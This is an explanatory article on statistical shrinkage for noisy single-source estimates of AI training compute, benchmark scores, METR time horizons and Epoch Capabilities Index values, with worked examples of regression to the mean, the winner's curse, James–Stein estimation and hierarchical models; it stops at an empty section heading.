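# Shrinking noisy single-source estimates of AI compute and capability

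## What is a single-source estimate of AI compute or capability?

A single-source estimate is a figure that rests on one report, one test or one analyst's reconstruction, with no independent check. Many published figures for how much computation went into an AI model, or how capable the model is, are single-source estimates. Shrinkage is a statistical method for correcting noisy estimates by moving them part of the way toward the values one would have expected before seeing them.

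OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the model's abilities and safety but gives "no further details" about its size, hardware or training computation, citing competition and safety as the reasons. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its analysts had no access to OpenAI's records. According to *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's model database, they used secondhand reporting to roughly estimate the hardware and the length of the training run.

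The reconstruction multiplies the number of chips by their average speed and the length of the run. According to unofficial accounts, OpenAI used 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each of which can perform 312 trillion operations a second at its peak. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) gives the length of the run as 90 to 100 days. Training runs fall well short of peak speed. If the chips averaged a third of it for 95 days, they performed 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. If they averaged half, which is still within the range that Epoch AI considers typical, the total is 3.2 × 10²⁵. OpenAI has published nothing that would show which fraction is closer to the truth.

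It isn't clear how uncertain the figure is. Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of its least certain grade, for which the 90% interval extends a factor of 31 in either direction. The Decoder reported a much narrower range from Epoch's researchers, between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

### The four quantities

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It is a total, whereas FLOP/s is a speed. Epoch AI uses the term for the final training run only, which excludes earlier experiments. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run in total. If one source counts the experiments and another doesn't, their estimates can therefore differ by a factor of three without either being wrong.

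The other three quantities measure what a model can do. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025, can illustrate all three. A benchmark score is the share of tasks in a fixed test that a model solves. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists scores of 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions; 73% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs; and 38% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions from many fields. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test it comes from.

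The 50% time horizon is meant to be a more interpretable unit. It is the length of task that a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, gives a model many tasks of different lengths, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. Gemini 3 Pro's horizon is 3 hours and 44 minutes, which means it fails about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. The model itself may finish much faster.

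Finally, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. Epoch AI infers each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models tested on several benchmarks, and sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On this scale, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153. Only differences between scores are meaningful. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. Because Epoch fits all the models together, a model's score can change slightly even if nobody has retested it.

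An ECI score is less of a single-source estimate than the others because Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model. Four isn't many, though, and some results come from the developers, who may have picked favorable ones. Epoch runs its own evaluations and collects results from independent leaderboards to reduce that problem.

### Why compute goes on a logarithmic scale

The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, described a model that took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train, by Epoch AI's calculation. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 70 million times as much. On an ordinary axis, all but the last few models would be indistinguishable from zero. Analysts therefore use the base-10 logarithm of compute, which puts the two models at 18.8 and 26.7. One unit on this scale is a factor of ten, or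 one order of magnitude.

Logarithms also make errors easier to analyze. A compute estimate is a product, so errors in its inputs multiply. If an analyst assumes 20% too many chips and a utilization 50% too high, the estimate is 1.8 times too large. In base-10 logarithms these errors add (0.08 + 0.18 = 0.26), and most of the standard theory of errors deals with errors that add. Cottier and colleagues similarly drew uncertain inputs, such as staff pay and the ratio of total to final-run compute, from log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve.

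This is why people in the field describe an error as "a factor of three" rather than as plus or minus some number of FLOP. For GPT-4, a factor of three either way gives a range from 7 × 10²⁴ to 6.3 × 10²⁵. In raw FLOP, this range extends three times as far above the estimate as below it. On the logarithmic scale, it extends 0.48 units each way, about half an order of magnitude. A symmetric error in raw FLOP large enough to reach the top of this range would extend below zero at the bottom, which is impossible for an amount of compute.

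Time horizons are similar. In January 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. The interval extends 150 minutes below the estimate and 409 above it, but the corresponding ratios, 1.9 and 2.3, are much closer. Benchmark scores are different because they must fall between 0 and 100%. ECI scores need no logarithm because Epoch built the scale so that equal differences should mean equal gains.

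### Random and systematic error

The source error is the difference between a source's estimate and the true value. Some of this error may be random, making some estimates too high and others too low, and some may be systematic, shifting every estimate from that source in the same direction.

Suppose a model's true training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, or 25.0 on the logarithmic scale, and an analyst can use either of two methods. Each method returns one of four values with equal chance:

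| Method | Possible estimates (log₁₀ FLOP) | Bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24.6, 24.8, 25.2, 25.4 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| B | 25.2, 25.3, 25.3, 25.4 | 0.3 | 0.005 | 0.095 |

Bias is the distance from the true value to the method's average estimate. Method A has no bias because its errors cancel. Method B's estimates are 0.3 too high on average, which is a factor of two. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average, so it measures only their scatter. The variance of a source's random error is written σ². Mean squared error is the average squared distance of the estimates from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the squared bias. For method B that is 0.005 + 0.09 = 0.095.

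Single estimates from the two methods have almost the same mean squared error, but averaging several estimates helps method A much more. Averaging four independent estimates cuts the mean squared error to 0.025 for method A but only to 0.091 for method B, because averaging doesn't reduce method B's bias. An analyst with a single report can't tell which situation applies, since both methods can return the same value, such as 25.4.

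Real cases usually mix the two. Cottier and colleagues estimated training costs once from hardware prices and energy use, and once from cloud rental prices for chips. The rental method gave costs about twice as high on average, which they consider an overstatement because most leading developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals. But the two methods gave similar growth rates, at 2.4 and 2.5 times per year. A constant factor of two shifts every point on a logarithmic chart by the same amount without changing the slope. The bias therefore matters far more for estimating what one model cost than for estimating how fast costs are rising.

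In its January revision, METR enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and retested 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Most of the new values were inside the old confidence intervals, so chance in the selection of tasks could explain much of the change. But METR also thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which would affect many models at once. The human completion times are another possible source of bias. METR had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long, the horizons of the strongest models are also too long, and repeating the runs would not reveal the error.

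Shrinkage addresses random error by moving an estimate toward a reference value, which is the value expected before seeing the report. Suppose a source reports that a new model used ten times as much compute as expected from other models of its date. The model may really be exceptional, or the source may have overestimated, and usually the most likely explanation is some of both. The adjusted estimate therefore belongs between the report and the reference value, closer to the report when the source is reliable and closer to the reference value when it is poor. This makes the estimate too low for a truly exceptional model. Shrinkage accepts this bias to reduce variance, which can lower the mean squared error over many estimates. It does not protect against systematic error. If every source overstates compute by a factor of two and the reference value comes from those same sources, the adjusted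 estimate will also be too high.

### Who uses these figures, and what developers publish

Forecasters use single-source estimates to extend trends. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a threefold error in one model's compute equals about eight months of progress. Epoch AI also finds that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Sometimes a forecast depends on one reconstructed point. Cottier and colleagues projected a billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027 by applying the growth rate of training costs to their own estimate of $40 million for GPT-4. If the true cost was twice that, the projected date would be more than nine months earlier.

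Auditors and others who check developers' claims face the same problem. Inflection said that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than the 10²⁵ FLOP Inflection had reported for its previous, weaker model. Epoch assumed that the newer model had used at least as much compute as the older one and recorded 10²⁵ FLOP. But the check on Inflection's claim depends on the accuracy of the GPT-4 estimate. The conflict would also disappear if GPT-4 had used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP or more, which is well within that estimate's uncertainty.

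Regulators use compute thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in the European Union's AI Act. Epoch searched for models above that threshold and found 33. It listed another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but could not confidently rule out.

Developers of the leading closed models, whose weights are not public, now publish very little that would help outsiders estimate training compute. Stanford HAI (2026) notes in its annual AI Index that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration for several of their most resource-intensive systems. It adds that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently, but that looks optimistic for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's table of models released up to June 2026 has a figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP), whose weights anyone can download, but none for OpenAI's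 GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table does include two closed models from the summer of 2025, GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP) and Grok 4 (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), but Epoch grades both figures as speculative.

Later updates don't seem to have filled the gap. In September 2026 Epoch AI still named Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. None of the ten short analyses listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from mid-September to mid-November 2026 gives a compute figure for a closed 2026 model. Larger runs have quite possibly taken place. If compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, the largest run by July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is an extrapolation, and no one has reported such a run.

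Company-wide totals are a weak substitute for estimates of a single model's compute, because companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of the computing capacity that five leading developers use, but not all of that capacity goes to training the models they release. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024, OpenAI spent only about $500 million of its roughly $5 billion in research compute on the final training runs of released models.

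Outsiders know much more about what these models can do, because anyone with access can test them. On September 16, 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI score of 166, two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. A lead that small is hard to interpret because the scores are uncertain. In the table of models up to June, Claude Fable 5 had a score of 161, with an interval from 158 to 169.

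## Why do the most extreme estimates tend to overshoot?

The top score in a ranking is usually partly due to luck, even if every test behind the ranking is fair. The same is true of the largest training run in a database and the longest time horizon on a chart. This happens because people pick out these figures for being the highest, so it can happen even when developers don't exaggerate and analysts are careful.

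### Regression to the mean

Suppose 80 models each took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another 20 each took 10²⁶. An analyst estimates the compute of all 100. In each group, half of the estimates are right, a quarter are ten times too high and a quarter are ten times too low, so the estimates are unbiased on a logarithmic scale.

| Reported value (log₁₀ FLOP) | Reports | Too high | Correct | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
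| 27 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 25 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 5 |
| 24 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Over the whole table, 25 reports are too high and 25 are too low, but of the 35 reports at 10²⁶ FLOP or above, 25 are too high and none is too low. Smaller models are so common that overestimates of them outnumber the correct estimates of the large ones. Although the errors average zero for any given model, they don't average zero among reports that give the same figure, and that figure is all a reader has. The effect reverses at the bottom of the table, where all 20 reports of 10²⁴ FLOP are too low.

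Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The name goes back to Francis Galton's *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), which found that the children of unusually tall or short parents were, on average, only about two-thirds as far from the population's average height as their parents.

A second measurement of an extreme case will usually be less extreme. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a student who scores very high on a midterm and lower on the final exam without having become less able. Similarly, a model that tops a benchmark and then scores lower on new tasks may not have changed.

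Averaging the high figures doesn't remove the overshoot. *Regressive research*, an article about experiments on unconscious mental processes, criticizes researchers who select participants by test score and then assume that the errors within the selected group cancel out. In the compute example, the 35 high reports overstate the truth by an average of 0.71 orders of magnitude, a factor of about five. Collecting more reports of that size from the same analyst would not change that factor.

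### The winner's curse

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry was earning so little from drilling rights it had bought at auction in the Gulf of Mexico. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) sets out their reasoning. The rights to a tract are worth roughly the same to every company. Each company's experts estimate that value, and even if the estimates are right on average, they vary a great deal. The companies with the highest estimates tend to bid the most, so the winner is often a company whose experts overestimated the tract's value.

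Thaler distinguishes two ways the winning bidder can suffer. It may pay more than the tract is worth, or it may make a smaller profit than its experts predicted. Only the second, milder version matters for AI figures, where nobody is bidding and the harm is that the selected estimate is too high.

The winner's curse gets worse as the number of bidders grows. Capen and his coauthors asked how a company should feel after winning against 50 others. A careful bidder would lower its estimate more when there are more bidders, but people don't seem to do this naturally. In laboratory auctions that Thaler describes, small groups of bidders earned about 65% of the profit that theory predicted. Groups of six or seven bid more aggressively and lost $0.88 per auction, when theory predicted a profit of $4.68.

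The highest estimate can be too high even when the typical estimate is too low. Bazerman and Samuelson auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students. The students' average estimate was $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. So even if outsiders generally underestimate compute, a record compute estimate may still be too high.

The evidence from actual oil leases is less clear. At the 1969 Alaska North Slope sale, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million, which fits the theory but doesn't prove that anyone overpaid. One later study of the Gulf leases found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. Another, which made different assumptions about oil prices and discount rates, found that the leases were profitable, although 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by bidding less. It is therefore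 still debatable how much companies overbid. But the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high as a matter of arithmetic, and a bidder who allows for this can avoid the loss.

### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that the same thing happens in any decision where someone estimates the value of several options and takes the highest. Suppose every estimate is unbiased, and one of the options is truly the best. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's estimate, because the decision maker took the highest. The best option's estimate equals its true value on average. So the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of the best option, and no option is worth more than that. With V for an estimate, μ for a true value and E for an average over many repetitions:

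E[V of chosen] ≥ E[V of best] = μ of best ≥ E[μ of chosen]

The chosen option therefore disappoints on average, unless the estimates are so good that the best option always comes out on top.

With three equally good options and a standard error of 1, the expected disappointment is 0.85. It shrinks when the options really differ, because luck then has less influence on which one is chosen. But it shrinks more slowly than the original paper indicated, as Smith and Winkler (2007) reported after correcting an error in their simulation. If neighboring options are one standard error apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally published. At two standard errors, the choice is right 92% of the time and the expected disappointment is still 0.21.

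The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse doesn't mean the decision is bad. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best choice, and the only mistake is to take its estimate at face value. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the choice itself can be worse, because noisy estimates are more often the highest.

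### Ten identical models

Suppose ten models would each solve 78% of an unlimited supply of tasks, and each takes a 500-task test. The standard error of a score is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 500), or 1.85 percentage points. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.54 standard errors above the center. The top model should therefore score about 2.9 points too high, near 81%. It should lead the runner-up by about a point and the last model by almost six, although all ten are equally good.

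In practice the models take the same 500 tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so only luck specific to each model affects the ranking. If the models' errors have correlation r, this individual luck makes up a share 1 − r of the variance. The expected excess is therefore the figure for independent errors multiplied by √(1 − r), which means a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

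| Models tested | Excess of the top score, r = 0 | Excess of the top score, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 2.9 points | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 2.3 points |

Each extra model adds less to the excess than the one before, so the first few dozen account for most of it. Real models also differ in ability, which lowers the excess further. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that it is 0.9 points for the two systems tied at the top of SWE-bench Verified, a test that also has 500 tasks. A longer test reduces the excess, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

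### Ranking, publication and attention

A leaderboard selects by ranking. All the candidates are visible, so an analyst can count them and estimate how much of the top score is luck. As Xu and colleagues point out, this error comes from chance in which tasks are sampled, so keeping the test questions secret doesn't remove it.

A developer might test one model with ten different prompts or sets of tools and publish only the best result. If the ten setups are equally good and their errors are independent, the published score is 2.9 points too high on average, the same as in the ten-model example. But a reader sees only one score, with a standard error of 1.85 points, and has no way to know about the other nine. For that reader the error is systematic, because it pushes every score published this way upward. Xu and colleagues therefore treat selective reporting as a separate bias from the one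 they correct.

Selective attention can bias the figures people hear even when every estimate is published. Suppose ten analysts independently estimate the training compute of the same closed model, each with a standard error of a factor of three. If journalists repeat only the highest estimate because it is the most surprising, the number most people hear will be too high by a factor of about 5.4 on average. This is similar to the oil companies' situation, since all ten estimates are of the same unknown quantity. The best remedy is to find the other nine estimates and average all ten. That average would typically be off by a factor of only 1.4, assuming the analysts didn't all rely on the same leak. When the surprising figure is a low one, such as the cost of an unusually cheap training run, the number people hear will tend to be too low instead.

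### Karnofsky's argument for a prior

Often there are no other estimates, so any correction has to use something else known about the quantity. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He doesn't name the optimizer's curse, as Coverage Critic (2019) notes, but he is dealing with much the same problem.

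Karnofsky was criticizing donors who multiplied several rough guesses to estimate how much good a dollar could do. They admitted that the result was unreliable but still treated it as the expected value, because they thought it was as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky replied that this ignores what the donor already knew about how much good such donations usually do. In Bayesian statistics this earlier knowledge is called a prior, and its center serves as the reference value. Even a very high estimate should hardly shift the prior if the estimate is very rough.

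A ranking by raw averages puts a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, though most people would trust the older one more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate dealt with this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Under the same rule, the new restaurant would get 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

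Karnofsky takes the idea much further for extravagant claims, where a larger claim can lead to a lower adjusted estimate. Suppose the prior is a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X with an error as large as X. The adjusted value is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1 but only about 0.01 for a claim of 100. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the general method but objected that a bell curve is the wrong distribution for such cases. The result also requires the error to grow with the claim. That isn't generally true of compute estimates on a logarithmic scale, where a reconstruction of 10²⁷ FLOP can be as precise, as a ratio, as one of 10²⁵. A higher report should then still lead to a higher adjusted estimate.

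### Can a prior justify ignoring evidence?

The most serious objection is that people can use a prior to dismiss unwelcome evidence. Someone has to choose the comparable cases, and a low enough reference value, held firmly enough, will outweigh almost any report. Karnofsky prefers an intuitive prior to a formula that leaves out most of what he knows, but he admits that people can use intuition to justify conclusions they already favor.

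Another commenter on the post, David Barry, showed how much the choice matters. He took a published estimate of about $100 per life saved, assumed that it described a charity near the top 5%, and calculated what a typical charity would spend to save a life. If the middle 95% of charities span one order of magnitude, the typical cost is $260. If they span four, it is $4,500. People who start from such different values can disagree completely about a new charity before they have looked at it.

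AI figures can be abused in the same way. Frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so a reference value that was accurate a year ago is now 0.7 too low on the logarithmic scale. An analyst who believes progress is slowing could keep the old value, discount each new report as an outlier, and never notice the growth.

The size of the adjustment has to depend on the estimate's error, so a precise measurement should not be dismissed. In GiveWell's post, Karnofsky criticizes people who multiply a figure they distrust by an arbitrary 10% or 20%, and he warns that too strong a prior means "simply ignoring new evidence". He also gives more weight to conclusions supported by several unrelated lines of analysis. Suppose a source's random error is as large as the spread of true values around the reference, and the source reports ten times the reference value. The adjusted estimate keeps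 half the distance on the logarithmic scale, which gives 3.2 times the reference. If five independent sources of that quality all report ten times the reference, the estimate keeps five-sixths of the distance and rises to 6.8 times. An analyst who discounted each report separately would wrongly stay at 3.2 no matter how many arrived.

Doubt can also be a reason to investigate. After making the conceptual argument, GiveWell examined a well-known set of cost-effectiveness estimates for foreign aid and found serious flaws, as it recounts in *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. Such flaws are much better grounds for discounting a figure than a prior alone.

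The reply works well when people write their priors down and less well when the priors are intuitive, as Karnofsky prefers, because nobody else can check an intuition. He relied on intuition because there was no agreed group of comparable charities and no data on their average. Databases of comparable models exist for compute and benchmark scores, so an analyst can state the reference value and the spread before seeing a new report. Others can then check whether the analyst raises surprisingly low figures by the same rule that lowers the high ones.

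## How is the size of the adjustment calculated?

Once an analyst has written down a reference value and a spread, a short formula gives the size of the adjustment:

adjusted value = reference + w × (report − reference)

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance of the source's random error, and τ² is the variance of true values around the reference. The weight w is the fraction of the distance between the reference and the report that remains after the adjustment.

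### Deriving the weight

Suppose that true values follow a bell curve around the reference value m, with variance τ². Suppose also that the source's reports follow a bell curve around the true value μ, with variance σ². The report is y. By Bayes' theorem, the plausibility of any candidate for μ after the report is its plausibility beforehand multiplied by the probability of getting y if that candidate is right. For bell curves the product is proportional to

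exp(−(μ − m)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(y − μ)² / 2σ²)

This is largest where (μ − m)²/τ² + (y − μ)²/σ² is smallest. One term grows as μ moves away from the reference and the other as it moves away from the report, so the best value is a compromise. Setting the derivative to zero gives

(μ − m)/τ² = (y − μ)/σ²

and solving for μ gives m + w(y − m), with w as above. Multiplying two bell curves produces another bell curve, so its peak is also its mean. This curve is the posterior. Its precision, meaning one divided by its variance, is the sum of the two precisions 1/τ² and 1/σ². Its variance is therefore τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is smaller than both τ² and σ².

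Suppose comparable models average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 6 points in their true scores, and someone reports 78% for a new model.

| Standard error of the report | Weight | Adjusted score | Posterior standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.80 | 74.4% | 2.7 points |
| 6 points | 0.50 | 69.0% | 4.2 points |
| 12 points | 0.20 | 63.6% | 5.4 points |

The formula squares the standard error, so doubling it from 6 to 12 points cuts the estimate's weight from a half to a fifth.

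As σ² goes to zero, meaning the source measured the model almost perfectly, w goes to 1 and the adjusted value becomes the report. As τ² goes to zero, meaning the analyst assumed beforehand that all such models are alike, w goes to 0 and the adjusted value becomes the reference, whatever the report was. The posterior variance goes to zero in both cases, but in the second the certainty is only as good as the analyst's assumption. A huge τ² also sends w to 1, so anyone who takes a noisy report at face value is in effect assuming that the true value could have been almost anything.

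The same weight can be derived without assuming bell curves. If a model's true value lies a distance d from the reference, the adjusted value has a bias of (1 − w)d toward the reference and a variance of w²σ², so its mean squared error is (1 − w)²d² + w²σ². Across all models, d² averages τ². Among rules that keep a fixed share of the distance from the reference, the one with w = τ²/(τ² + σ²) therefore has the smallest average squared error for any distribution of true values with variance τ².

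Shrinkage reduces the average error across all models but increases the expected error for models far from the average. If a model's true score is a distance d from the average, the raw report has the lower mean squared error whenever d² is greater than 2τ² + σ². In the example above, with a standard error of 6 points, this applies to models whose true score is more than 10.4 points from the average, or about 8% of models if true scores follow a bell curve.

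### The James–Stein result

So far the analyst has needed to know τ². In 1955 Charles Stein proved something that, according to the book chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, "shocked the statistical world". The usual way to estimate several unrelated quantities is to measure each one and report the measurement. Stein showed that when there are at least three quantities, another method always has a smaller expected total squared error. He and Willard James later published a simple version. For k quantities with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance σ², the analyst picks any reference values, adds up the squared distances between the reports and the references to get S, and uses the weight

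w = 1 − (k − 2)σ² / S

The factor (k − 2)σ²/S estimates the weight derived above. If the true values are scattered around the references with variance τ², the factor is on average exactly σ²/(τ² + σ²), which is 1 − w. When the reports are widely scattered, S is large, so the adjustment is small.

The guarantee holds even if there is no such scatter and the references are bad guesses. Suppose there are 18 quantities, each reported with an error variance of 1. The expected total squared error of the raw reports is then 18. The James–Stein estimates reduce it to 2 if the references are perfect, and to at most 10.5 if the true values are typically one standard error from the references. If the true values are ten standard errors away, the total is about 17.9, so bad references remove nearly all of the benefit but don't make the expected total error worse than that of the raw reports.

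Efron and Morris (1977) explained the result to general readers in *Scientific American* using a baseball example, which they had analyzed in full in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (1975). They took 18 major-league players' batting averages, the share of attempts that produced a hit, from each player's first 45 attempts of the 1970 season and used them to predict his average for the rest of the season. The early averages ran from .156 to .400, but most of that variation was luck. The estimated weight on each player's own average was only 0.21, so each estimate moved almost four-fifths of the way toward the group average of about .265. This reduced the total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gives all the players roughly the same error variance.

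The adjustment improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included as an unusually good hitter to make the test harder. The adjustment lowered his average from .400 to .290, and he went on to hit .346, so the raw figure was .054 too high and the adjusted one .056 too low. The adjusted prediction was furthest off for Thurman Munson. The adjustment raised his average from .178 to .244, but he went on to hit .316.

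James and Stein's theorem is about total error across a group, so shrinkage can still make the estimate for one member worse. Efron and Morris point out that the expected squared error for a single member of a group of k can be up to k/4 times that of its raw report. Members that really do differ from the rest are most at risk, such as Clemente in their baseball example. This matters for AI because people often want to know about one frontier model rather than the average accuracy of a whole table.

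One remedy is to limit how far the adjustment can move any figure. With a limit of 0.68 standard errors, Clemente's estimate came out at .351, very close to his later average. The limit cuts the largest possible expected error for one player from 4.6 times that of the raw figure to 1.5 times, while keeping 80% of the expected reduction in total error. In this sample, though, the total error was somewhat larger than with the full adjustment, and Munson's estimate got worse.

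### When some reports are noisier than others

If every report has the same error, shrinkage toward a common reference moves the scores closer together without changing their order. The order can change when the errors differ. Efron and Morris show this with rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest measured rate was 29% above the rate predicted from its residents' ages, but the standard error was 30 percentage points. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points. After the adjustment, the first city was 3.5% above its expected rate and ranked twelfth, while the second was 19% above and ranked first.

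The same thing would happen to a benchmark ranking if the top model was scored on a short test and the others on a long one. The analyst then calculates a separate weight for each model, using that model's own σ² and the same τ² for all models.

### Estimating the weight from six scores

Empirical Bayes gets the reference value and the spread from the group of estimates itself. Suppose six models score 60, 64, 68, 70, 74 and 84% on 50 tasks each. The calculation has four steps:

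1. The average score is 70%, which becomes the reference value.
2. The observed variance of the scores is 0.00704. (This divides the sum of squared distances from the average by five, because the average came from the same six scores.)
3. A model that solves 70% of tasks would have a sampling variance of 0.7 × 0.3 / 50 = 0.0042 on this test. This is σ².
4. The observed variance contains both real differences and luck, so τ² is roughly 0.00704 − 0.0042 = 0.00284. The weight is 0.00284 / 0.00704 = 0.40.

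The top score therefore becomes 70 + 0.40 × 14, or 75.6%. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use the same kind of calculation for a language model's accuracy on individual topics, but they get the reference value from a regression. If the observed variance is smaller than the sampling variance, the subtraction gives a negative number, so they set τ² to zero, which moves every score all the way to its reference value.

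James–Stein gives a different weight for the same six models. When the reference is the group's own average, the constant k − 2 becomes k − 3, so the weight is 1 − 3 × 0.0042 / 0.0352 = 0.64, where 0.0352 is the sum of the squared distances from the average. The positive-part version replaces negative weights with zero, which makes no difference here.

| Raw score | Adjusted, w = 0.40 | Adjusted, w = 0.64 |
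|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.0% | 63.6% |
| 64% | 67.6% | 66.1% |
| 68% | 69.2% | 68.7% |
| 70% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 74% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| 84% | 75.6% | 79.0% |

Both methods are valid. Subtracting the variances gives an unbiased estimate of τ² unless the result has to be set to zero. But the weight depends on one divided by the observed variance, and the reciprocal of a noisy number is too large on average. Subtraction therefore tends to shrink too much when there are few models, and James–Stein corrects for this by using k − 3 instead of k − 1. The choice would hardly matter for 100 models with the same observed variance, since the weights would be 0.40 and 0.42.

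Six scores are too few to estimate τ² precisely, and the 3.4-point gap for the top model understates that uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for the spread of true scores runs from zero to about 20 points. Across that interval, the weights range from 0 to 0.90, and the adjusted top score ranges from 70% to 82.6%. If all six models were equally good, their scores would still vary at least as much as they did here about 14% of the time.

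The estimate of τ² also depends heavily on the 84% score, the one that most needs adjusting. Without it, the observed variance of the other five scores is 0.0029, less than luck alone would produce on average, so the estimated τ² is zero. The only sign that these models differ is therefore the top score, which may be a lucky result.

### What a hierarchical model adds

A hierarchical model estimates the individual scores, their average and their spread together. It uses the data to assign a probability to each possible value of τ², instead of using a single value. It then calculates the adjusted scores for each value and averages them, weighted by those probabilities.

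If the analyst treats all values of the average and of τ as equally plausible beforehand, the weight for the six models averages 0.49 and the top model's adjusted score is about 77%, between the two earlier answers. More importantly, the posterior standard deviation for the top model rises from 4.1 points, with the weight fixed at 0.40, to about 6.3 in the hierarchical model, which includes the uncertainty in the average and τ. The raw score's standard error was 6.5 points, so with only six models the adjustment lowers the top score but barely reduces its uncertainty.

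The hierarchical model still needs a prior for τ. If the analyst expects small differences and uses an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 points, the top score becomes about 74%. Priors at this upper level are called hyper-priors, and Hayashi (2025) proposes a hierarchical model without one because the choice can affect the results significantly. Data from a large group would outweigh most reasonable priors, but data from six models don't, so the analyst should at least show the results under more than one prior.

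*Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models* (Fairall and Glinnan, 2026) works through a case with unequal errors and a known τ². Noisier estimates move further toward the common average and count for less in calculating it. Suppose τ is 5 points and the typical model solves 70% of tasks. The weight on a model's own score is then 0.37 if it was tested on 50 tasks and 0.86 if it was tested on 500. If the analyst has no other information about the average, the longer test counts 2.3 times as much toward it, whereas a simple average would count both tests equally.

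Fairall and Glinnan also recommend reporting results for a range of pooling strengths. For a small group of AI models, that would mean printing the adjusted top score at weights of, say, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Readers could then see whether a conclusion depends on the choice of weight, which the data barely determine.

### Counting successes

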